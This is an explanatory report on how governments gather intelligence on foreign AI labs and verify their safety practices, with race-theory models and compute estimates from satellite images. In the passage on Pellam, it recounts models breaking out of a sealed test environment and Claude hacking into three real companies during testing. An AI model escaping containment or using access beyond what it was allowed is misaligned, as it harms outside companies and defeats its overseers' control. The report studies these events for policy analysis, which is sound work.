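# Intelligence gathering on rival AI projects and the verification of safety at foreign labs

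## What a government would have to know about a foreign AI lab

Governments that compete in artificial intelligence try to find out what their rivals' companies are building and how carefully they build it. They can gather intelligence, which means collecting information about another state or its companies without their agreement, from open or secret sources. They can also use verification, an agreed process by which one party judges whether another is keeping a stated commitment. Both methods have long been used in arms control but are very new to AI. The main case is the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies and watch each other's.

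Governments care about safety at foreign labs because a bad enough accident in one country would harm others. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) name two such dangers: models that make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and systems that escape human control. They add that even well-meaning companies have competitive reasons to give these dangers too little attention.

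Suppose a government hears that a foreign lab has skipped the safety tests on its newest model. The rumour would be plausible, since Baker and colleagues cite press reports from 2023 and 2024 that leading AI companies had rushed products out and fallen short of promises to invest in safety. To confirm or refute it, the government would need to know which tests were allegedly skipped, on which version of the model and before which step, and whether the lab had ever promised to run them. Very little of this is visible from outside because of how a lab makes a model.

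### From chips to release

To build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, a lab buys or rents thousands of AI chips and runs them together for weeks or months. This computation, called the training run, adjusts an enormous set of numbers, the model weights, until the model predicts text well. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions and work through problems. The finished weights are the model, and they fit on a few ordinary disk drives, so anyone who copies them gets most of the value of the training run.

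"Compute" means the processing power used to train an AI model. The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the time they run. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 40% of full speed.

The lab should then test the model. Staff and sometimes outsiders try to find out whether it can help with a cyberattack or a weapon, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards hold. Meanwhile, the lab's engineers often start using the model to write code and help build its successor, well before any customer sees it. This internal use matters a good deal for safety, but it isn't visible from outside the lab.

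A lab can release a model by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling access, or by publishing the weights, which it cannot undo. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, calls a model "open-weight" if anyone can download and run its weights, and reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code.

### The labs, and the distance between them

The strongest American models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but China has more contenders. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) lists Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba among the companies catching up.

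A government would have to know how far behind a foreign lab is, but the answer depends on the measure. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it 93 days behind, because an American model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score on a common index that much earlier. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, put the October gap at about 3 percent of performance, which has no obvious conversion into months.

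Estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared open models with closed ones on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, since a lab can train towards questions it has seen. Three to nine months is a fair range for December 2026, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months as American restrictions take effect.

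The American lead in chips is much larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one.

### Five questions, from easy to hard

A government can ask whether a foreign AI project exists, how large it is, what its models can do, what its leaders intend, and how safely it works. Each of these leaves less evidence than the one before.

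A lab's existence is mostly a matter of public record, because commercial labs advertise. Even a hidden project needs chips, electricity, land and engineers, so it leaves a record somewhere, such as a customs entry, a grid contract, a planning file or a job advertisement. A single model is much easier to hide than a lab. Raschka cautions that labs may have reached a given score earlier with private models, and the "newest model" in the rumour may be one that no outsider has heard of.

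A government can estimate a foreign data centre's computing capacity from the cooling equipment on its roof, because AI chips turn nearly all the power they draw into heat that the building has to remove. Cottier and Bye (2026) used this method in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* to measure a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. From the type, size and number of cooling units in satellite images, they estimated how much heat four buildings could remove, and from that calculated that the computers inside had about 286 megawatts of power available. They inferred which chips were probably installed from Huawei's chip sales in the months before each building opened. Water vapour over a cooling tower and coloured ghosting around the fans, a sign of movement, suggested that the machines were running in three of the buildings; the fourth had yet to start. They estimated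 that those three had the capacity of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

If one lab had all those chips for 90 days, at the same 40% of full speed, it could carry out a training run of about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The images do not show whether any lab did this or whether the chips were used that summer to answer customers' questions. A lab's chips can also be in another country. The newsletter essay *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in data centres just outside China, an arrangement that the US government moved to block in November.

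A foreign model's abilities are easy to judge after release but very hard to judge before, because no outside government can test a model still inside the lab without help. The developer's own technical report offers some evidence, but it tends to flatter the model. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it placed the model about eight months behind the American leaders and found it weaker than DeepSeek's report suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. One benchmark measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a complete working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an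 average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

There is plenty of written evidence about intentions, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan inferred from national programmes such as "AI Plus" that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals and schools, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence. That may be right about the policymakers, but it does not establish what the founder of a Chinese lab wants.

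An analyst in Beijing has the same difficulty. On 4 August the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to go over a plan for the government to spend 30 days testing new models' hacking ability before release. Cain (2026), in *China has subverted the AI race*, describes the plan as voluntary and largely classified, so most of it was hard to read from abroad. President Trump's remark on 26 September that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", reported in Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), was easy to read, and taken alone it suggests a government with no interest in caution.

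Safety is the hardest of the five to assess, partly because safety testing costs so little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* roughly estimates that the kind of testing done by two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, might cost a large company $25 million, or a thousandth of the price of a very large training run. People at the labs thought 1% was closer, once staff, complexity and delay were counted. The upper bound of the Horinger estimate is about four times its lower bound, so a lab could drop every safety test it runs and the change would be too small to detect. The evidence, where it exists, is in logs, staff calendars, access lists and people's memories.

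### The parts of safety practice

Whether a lab works safely is too vague a question to check. Safety practice, meaning what a lab does to keep its models from causing serious harm, has several parts, and a lab can be good at one and careless about another. The table lists the parts, with results for an invented company, Pellam.

| Part | What to check | Where the trace lies | Pellam |
|---|---|---|---|
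| Tests before internal use | Did testing for dangerous abilities come before staff put the model to work? | Dated test logs, access records | Fails: engineers used the model for five weeks first |
| Tests before release | Did the version that customers got go through the tests? | Test logs, published report | Passes |
| Containment | Could the model reach the internet or other systems during tests? | Network settings and logs | Fails: one test machine had an open connection, which nobody noticed |
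| Monitoring | Does anyone review what the model does, for staff as well as customers? | Alert records, duty rosters | Passes for customers, fails for staff |
| Security of weights | Who can copy the weights, and would anyone notice? | Access lists, audits | Passes |
| Staff and compute for safety | What share goes to safety work, and is it shrinking? | Payroll, chip schedules | Mixed: more staff, a smaller share of the chips |
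| Authority to halt | Can a named person stop a training run or a release? | Written policy, past cases | Unknown: the policy exists, but nobody has ever used it |

People used Pellam's model for five weeks before anyone tested its safety, but the company completed every safety test before release. If a foreign government heard only the first fact, from an engineer who spoke to its intelligence officer, or only the second, from a company spokeswoman, it would have accurate information but a wrong picture of the company.

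The open connection is a worse problem, because nobody at Pellam could report it even if they wanted to. Something similar happened in 2026, as Cain recounts. After a rival's models broke out of a sealed test environment, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 tests. On 30 July it disclosed that its model Claude had hacked into three real companies, the first in April. Anthropic had wrongly told the model that it had no internet connection. Two of the companies did not know about the break-ins until Anthropic told them. A spy on Anthropic's staff in May would probably have learned nothing about the break-ins.

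Passing every check would not prove a lab safe. As Baker and colleagues point out about rules in general, one can establish beyond doubt that a model scored below a set level on a test of dangerous abilities and still need a separate argument that the level is the right one.

### Intelligence gathering, monitoring and verification

Monitoring falls between intelligence gathering and verification. In arms control, it means the continuing collection of data about an activity, with or without the consent of the people who carry it out. (Inside a lab, and in the table, it means keeping watch on what the models do.) Verification means judging whether a commitment has been kept, so without a commitment there is nothing to verify. If Pellam never promised to test its models before internal use, its five weeks may have been unwise but broke no agreement.

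The same satellite image can be used for intelligence, monitoring or verification. If an American agency buys an image of the Horinger cooling towers to learn about Huawei, that is intelligence. If it buys one every week, that is monitoring. If China had agreed to cap the computing power at the site, the weekly images would be evidence for verification, and officials would have to decide whether they showed a breach.

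In practice, intelligence gathering and verification overlap. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes verification as closely tied to the gathering of sensitive military intelligence, and therefore to secrecy. When American officials assess whether other countries are keeping their arms control obligations, they review all the available intelligence and any other relevant information, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009). Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of six possible layers of verification for AI. States know how to gather it and can do so alone, but it is adversarial and nobody knows how well it would work for AI. Third parties can also hardly check the result, so a government that accuses a foreign lab on the basis of a secret source is asking everyone else to take its word.

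Verification also has to allow for cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) uses "verifiability" for the extent to which states can determine whether others are complying, and US law sets a demanding standard for judging it. Under 22 U.S.C. § 2577, the Secretary of State must assume that the other side could use every method of concealment that the agreement does not expressly prohibit. If an agreement required labs to test models before release, the Secretary would have to assume that a lab could submit a safer version for testing and release another, unless the agreement expressly prohibited this.

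When a spy finds nothing, the government learns very little, because the lab may have run its tests or the spy may have asked the wrong person. If an agreement requires the lab to answer, a refusal is more informative. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could treat it as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

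## Does knowing more about a rival make an AI race safer?

Better information about a rival can make a race to invent something new and dangerous riskier. In models of ordinary arms build-ups, where each side makes more of a weapon it already has, better information tends to reduce risk, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). The paper also cites Albert Einstein as an example of how uncertainty about a rival favours speed over safety. He said after the Second World War that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

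### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to make the first powerful AI, and later work extends this model. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team can therefore improve its chances of winning by taking a safety shortcut, which means dropping, weakening or rushing a safety practice to move faster, but everyone shares the danger.

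A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins and the laggard can expect s(1 − e). The laggard holds back as long as

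s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the laggard past, so it chooses s = min(1, Δ/e).

With e = 0.8, a lead of 0.2 gives s = 0.25 and a 75% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.6 gives s = 0.75 and a 25% chance. With a lead of 0.8 or more, the leader can choose total safety and still stay ahead. The laggard never wins, but if it is close behind, the leader reduces safety to stay in front.

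Teams may know less than this. If teams don't know even their own capability, all n of them choose the same safety level, μ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take more risks than strong ones. Safety is capped at 1 in both cases. The table applies the formulas to two teams with e = 0.8. When μ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest. When μ is 2, it helps half as much.

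| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, μ = 1 | Chance of disaster, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 37.5% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 27% |
| Everyone's capability | 59% | 35% |

In both columns, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. It is a poor description of a leading lab in 2026, which tests its own models constantly. That leaves the lower two rows, and which of them is safer depends on μ. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. When they know everyone's capability, it is enough for the top two teams to be close. Both conditions become less likely as μ grows, but the chance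 that every team is weak falls much faster.

More teams usually make a race more dangerous. With full information and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 59% to 79%. The estimated risk therefore depends on whether one counts China as a single competitor or as a dozen labs.

### When luck affects who wins

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, but a weaker research team sometimes finishes first. Emery-Xu and colleagues kept most of the model, with two states as the teams, but made the result depend partly on luck. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20.

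They then compared unknown, private and public capabilities. The race was always at least as safe with unknown capabilities as with private ones. Making capabilities public had two opposite effects. States competed less if they discovered a wide gap between them, but cut safety sharply if the gap was narrow. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, the first effect was larger when decisiveness was below about 6, so the race was safer with public capabilities than with private ones. Above that, the second effect was larger.

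Cutting corners on safety gives a state less advantage when the race is less decisive, meaning that luck plays a larger part in who wins. Two states that can see they are close therefore become much more careful as decisiveness falls. If capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that don't know how weak their rival is, and these states become more careful only slowly as decisiveness falls. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 American officials could accurately forecast the time remaining. On this view, openness about AI capabilities helps most while it is unclear how to build the technology, and becomes dangerous when developers are close to succeeding. Nobody has measured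 decisiveness for AI, so it is hard to say which stage the race had reached by December 2026.

The historical evidence is mixed. The United States learned from Sputnik in October 1957 that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a close race, and hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, and its rivals did not race it. Most states that could see they were far behind the nuclear powers signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These cases fit the model reasonably well.

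The missile race fits less well. Emery-Xu and colleagues use it to show the harm of secrecy, because the US Air Force wrongly believed in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead. But in 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Knowing that it was far ahead ought to have reduced the pressure to build more, yet by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

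A laggard can also be dangerous when it is further behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they have learned to make it safer. If the laggard is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, it stays out unless it catches up. If it is fairly capable and very hostile, it gambles on deploying early, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. China's position in late 2026, a few months behind in models and much further behind in chips, could fit either description. Telling a laggard exactly how far behind it is might persuade it to give up or to gamble.

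In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a bargain in which the laggard agrees to keep out of one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only for some sizes of gap between them, so each side would need a fair idea of the other's capability before offering it.

### Finding out that a rival has slowed down

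Armstrong and Emery-Xu treat the race as a single decision. Over a longer period, each side can react to the other, and the most useful thing to know may be whether the rival has stopped. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks.

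In one model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Progress raises profits but also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. Beyond a certain point, each firm would rather stop, as long as the other stops too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because whoever stops first knows that the other will see it and follow.

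Delay undermines this. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the rival's progress keeps the risk of disaster alive. If news travels too slowly, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, and disaster is then certain. In a simplified version, news is too slow when it arrives at a rate below

rα/(λ − α + β).

Here r is the firms' impatience, α the growth in profit from a firm's own progress, β the loss from its rival's progress, and λ the rate at which disaster strikes. With r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, the limit is 1/15, so the news must take no more than 15 units of time on average. These numbers are illustrative, and the model's unit of time has no specified length in weeks or years.

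Faster news can do harm if the firms distrust each other. Suppose each thinks its rival might be a fanatic who will never stop. With slow news, two rational firms might still stop together at an agreed date, because each has a lot to lose by waiting to see what the other does. With faster news they have little to lose by waiting, so each waits for proof that the other has stopped, and neither stops. News has to become faster still before a firm does better by stopping first and relying on its rival to notice.

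Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each firm sees about a one-in-twelve chance that its rival is rational. The firms can stop together only if the average delay is above about 2.3 units of time, and stopping first is worthwhile only if the delay is below about 0.6. Between those delays, they race to disaster. A modest improvement in intelligence, which shortens the delay, could therefore be worse than none. At other delays, so little trust is enough to stop the race only because the technology in the example is extremely dangerous.

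A rival's most advanced work may also stay hidden for months. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety research improves at a steady rate, g, which is slower than full racing speed. Danger begins when the most capable AI model gets ahead of the safety research. Firms can race or pace themselves to stay level with that research, and their choice depends on the effective hazard, a single number that measures how dangerous racing is. If safety research moves at half of racing speed, for example, lasting restraint is impossible when the effective hazard is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing, and above 1, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

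Now suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, L, when the rival deploys its model. A firm that cheats can race unseen and build a lead of L(1 − g). With a six-month delay and g = 0.5, that lead equals three months of full-speed work, and the firm keeps it even if its rival starts racing after finding out. When the danger is low, the firms race however open they are, and when it is high enough, they can hold back at any delay. Better information therefore makes a difference only when the danger is moderate. Restraint then survives only if the delay is short enough, but even a short delay does not guarantee it, because racing is also an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside labs to shorten the delay.

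In the model, a hidden capability carries no risk until the firm deploys it, which makes the hidden period look safer than it is. The break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, so a real government has a second reason to care about what a foreign lab keeps secret.

### A rival's safety is a separate secret

Nearly all of this theory concerns knowledge of how capable or how fast a rival is. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, a team can learn its rival's capability but never sees its safety level, which it must infer by assuming the rival is rational. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has stopped or how far it has got, and their only safety effort is slowing down. These models mostly leave out direct information about a rival's safety practices, such as a rumour reaching a government that the rival has skipped tests.

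The Armstrong model can easily be extended to cover binding safety commitments. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of e = 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.25 because it fears that the laggard would otherwise overtake it by taking few precautions. If the laggard could bind itself to a safety level of 0.8, the leader could raise its own almost to 1 and still win. The leader's expected payoff would then rise from 0.25 to nearly 1, and the laggard's from 0.05 to nearly 0.2.

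But the laggard would then be strongly tempted to cheat. It could win the race by quietly dropping its safety level to 0.79, for an expected payoff of 0.79. Seeing the laggard behave well once would therefore be of little use to the leader, which would need to keep watching and notice a change early enough to respond. This supports verification much more strongly than it supports spying that succeeds only occasionally.

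*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing through the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human scientists. In the model, the period lasts 18 months if the labs race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule setting every lab's pace would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. The starting figures come largely from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as a scenario rather than an estimate.

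The labs in Gan's model spend a fixed 5% of their compute on safety. Making every lab spend 25% would cut the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6% if they kept racing. Safety audits, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, do not slow this race, because a lab still gains as much from going faster. Labs do slow down, to the same pace as under the common rule, if they all publish every research finding immediately, since nobody can then get ahead. Real labs publish late and withhold a lot, and few governments would want their companies' findings to reach a rival so quickly.

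*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how people respond to a competitor's safety choices. The study analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

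The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their rival had done so, with the odds nearly doubling by the estimates in the fullest regressions. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers ran the regression.

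Everyone in the experiment could see the rival's moves, so the experiment does not show whether secrecy would have led to safer play. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, unlike in a shared disaster. Still, the experiment suggests that news of a rival's shortcuts or caution encourages more of the same. How much a government gains from such news depends on what it already believed. If officials in Washington assume that Chinese labs skip their tests, proof would change little, but good evidence that the labs do run them could help a lot.

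### Where the assumptions fail

Most of these models include one kind of disaster, caused by the race's winner or leader. This assumption fits the fear that the most advanced system will escape control, but it fits the spread of dangerous abilities less well, because a lab that is behind can release a model that helps someone build a weapon while a safer rival is still ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues tested a version of the race model in which the loser's carelessness can also cause the disaster, and the race became more dangerous whatever the two sides knew. With enmity at 0.9 and the loser's safety counting as much as the winner's, their formula for unknown capabilities gives a safety level 45% lower than when only the winner's safety counts, unless the sides were already choosing total safety. Each state bears all of the lost speed from its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

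The assumption of rationality means that both sides know how dangerous the technology is and prefer losing to a disaster, which may not be true of governments. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. Less extreme preferences can also make a race more dangerous. In another version of the Emery-Xu model, states that mind a disaster less than others take more risks, and a more careful state that faces one of them lowers its own safety in response. Knowing how seriously a rival takes the danger may therefore be as useful as knowing how good its models are.

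The idea that an AI race has a single winner looks doubtful. The 2026 models partly drop it by letting firms that are behind keep earning profits, and it often failed in simulation games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions, held from 2020 to 2024, of Intelligence Rising, a game in which people play governments and AI companies. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time. Races often split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc then used military force to stop the other from deploying its system.

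Secrecy in the games rarely lasted. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often neglected it internally. Deception was common even when players had agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety. This evidence comes from the memories of the three people who ran the sessions, who designed the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. It is a reasonable guide to what intelligent people try under pressure, but a poor guide to how often real governments would do the same.

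The thefts matter for the theory because stealing a model changes the race as well as providing information about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave espionage out of their model, though they note that it probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. In the Armstrong model with e = 0.8, if a theft cut the lead from 0.6 to 0.3, a leader who knew about it would lower its safety level from 0.75 to 0.375, raising the chance of disaster from 25% to 62.5%. A leader who didn't know would stay at 0.75. The thief could then overtake by setting its own safety level just below 0.45, with a 55% chance of disaster.

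## How states gather intelligence on rival AI projects

A government can steal a rival's AI model, but it can also learn a good deal from sources that anyone can read or buy. These include satellite images, data on chip sales and job advertisements, which journalists use too. Intelligence services are the main users of intercepted messages, hacked networks and informants. Almost all of these sources show more about a lab's size or capability than about how carefully it works.

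### Satellite images and power

A large AI data centre is hard to hide from satellites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish one from a warehouse or a factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free satellite images show when builders clear the land and put the roof on, but counting the fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

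Permit applications are another source of information about American sites. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a developer normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application can include the number of generators, the owner's name and even blueprints. Many local governments put these files online, where foreign analysts can easily read them. Practice varies more abroad, so an analyst studying a Chinese site often has to rely on the images.

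Cottier and Bye's estimate that Huawei's Horinger campus has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 shows how much inference this kind of intelligence gathering takes. *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in Epoch AI's directory of data centres, gives the figures for each building.

| Step | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the buildings likely to hold AI chips | Dense cooling equipment in the west and south of the campus, very little in the north | 4 buildings |
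| Estimate the computer power their cooling can support | Type, size and number of cooling units | 286 megawatts |
| Allow for empty racks | Reported occupancy in the Horinger district, about 76% | 216 megawatts |
| Leave out the building that isn't running yet | No moving fans or vapour; a local government notice of completion in September | 170 megawatts |
| Infer which chips are inside | Huawei's sales about four months before each building opened | About 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs |
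| Convert to a common unit | Huawei's disclosures, which put a 910C at about 0.76 of an Nvidia H100 | 81,000 H100s |
| Compare with Colossus 2 | An estimated 1,112,000 H100s | 7% |

To get from cooling units to megawatts, Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from features such as the number and width of its fans. The power available to the computers is then

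heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for the heat from lights and power supplies. The method did very well on a Google building in Nebraska. Seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, and the flow of water stated in a permit implied about 212. It can also fail badly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook one kind of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

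The number of chips is more of a guess, because it rests on Huawei's sales. Cottier and Bye checked the result against Huawei's total sales of about 907,000 910C chips by March 2026. Horinger would have taken about 11% of them, which is plausible, but half that number would be plausible too. The allowance for empty racks is also an average for the whole district. If Huawei's three working buildings were full, they would have the capacity of about 107,000 H100s.

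The figure for Colossus 2 has a much firmer basis, because it rests largely on its owner's disclosure to investors. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceX's filing for its share sale described two clusters of 110,000 Nvidia processors each and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. Each of these chips does the work of about two and a half H100s, so the total is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. The 7% ratio also depends on the Horinger figure, which was inferred from rooftops. Epoch AI's 90% range for Horinger would put the true ratio anywhere from 3% to 13%.

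An analyst who knew only the Horinger site's power would overestimate its computing capacity. The buildings have about 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of the computing capacity, because Huawei's chips need about two and a half times as much electricity for the same work.

Epoch AI can name Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceX's own AI arm as users of Colossus 2 because companies announced the deals, but at Horinger it identifies only the owner of the chips, not their users. The method also misses some sites, such as Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that its directory covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%).

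National totals are even less certain. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put the capacity of all Chinese data centres, AI and non-AI, at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 for the United States, and found that published estimates for China differed by a factor of 15. The largest tenant of China's data centres files no annual report with American regulators, several of the largest data-centre landlords have never listed their shares, and most of the primary sources are in Chinese. Their own figure comes from a model that the firm SemiAnalysis sells to companies but doesn't publish, as the Federation of American Scientists points out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so outsiders can't easily check it.

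Satellite images and power data can show that a project exists and roughly how large it could be, but they provide almost no evidence about its safety practices.

### Chip purchases, customs records and rented computing

States can count AI chips more easily when they are sold than once they are inside a building. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so their accounts, together with customs declarations and export licences, cover much of the legal trade. These records mainly help states estimate the size of a project, but they can also reveal an unannounced one if an unfamiliar company suddenly buys thousands of chips. They are less useful for tracking smuggled chips or chips that a lab buys through an intermediary.

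ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total computing power from chip purchases. A companion ChinaTalk analysis instead estimates how much computing Chinese AI services and training would need, and arrives at a minimum of 558,000 H100s, including about 128,000 for training. It then assumes that only 20% of the fleet is in use at any time, with the rest in reserve, in transit or between jobs, which raises the total to 2.8 million. The 20% figure is uncertain because it comes from conversations and the range that other analysts commonly propose, and raising it to 40% would halve the total to 1.4 million.

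Many of the chips that Chinese labs use aren't in China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, estimated that China had remote access to foreign cloud capacity equivalent to one million H100s in 2026. Satellite images of Chinese sites would not show any of this capacity, which is about 12 times that of Horinger. The report forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it predates the American move in November to block such rentals.

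Rented chips have one advantage for an American analyst, because the cloud company has records of the customer. ChinaTalk argues that the US government needs a "know your customer" scheme, a rule that makes suppliers identify who is using their chips, to learn how China uses its computing power and how companies get around existing restrictions. With such records, an official might learn that a Chinese lab had rented 20,000 chips for three months, which would be good evidence of a training run. But a cloud company normally has no reason to know whether the customer tested the resulting model, or what the customer did if the tests went badly.

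### Job advertisements, tenders and leaks

Labs have to describe some of their work to hire people and buy equipment. A job advertisement lists the skills a lab wants and often names the team that is hiring. A public tender can specify the hardware, location and delivery date. One notice is rarely informative, but a few hundred over a year can show that a company is moving into robotics or setting up in a new city. These notices help establish that a project exists and how large it is. They are better evidence of intentions than satellite images, because companies usually hire people for work they want done.

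These notices are also among the few open sources that deal directly with safety. If a lab advertises for people to test its models for dangerous abilities, it probably plans to have such a team. The advertisement doesn't show that anyone got the job, or that the team can delay a release. An analyst reading the job pages of Pellam, the invented company that had more safety staff but gave them a smaller share of its chips, would have learned only about the hiring. The absence of advertisements is even weaker evidence, since a lab can move engineers from other work or hire through personal contacts.

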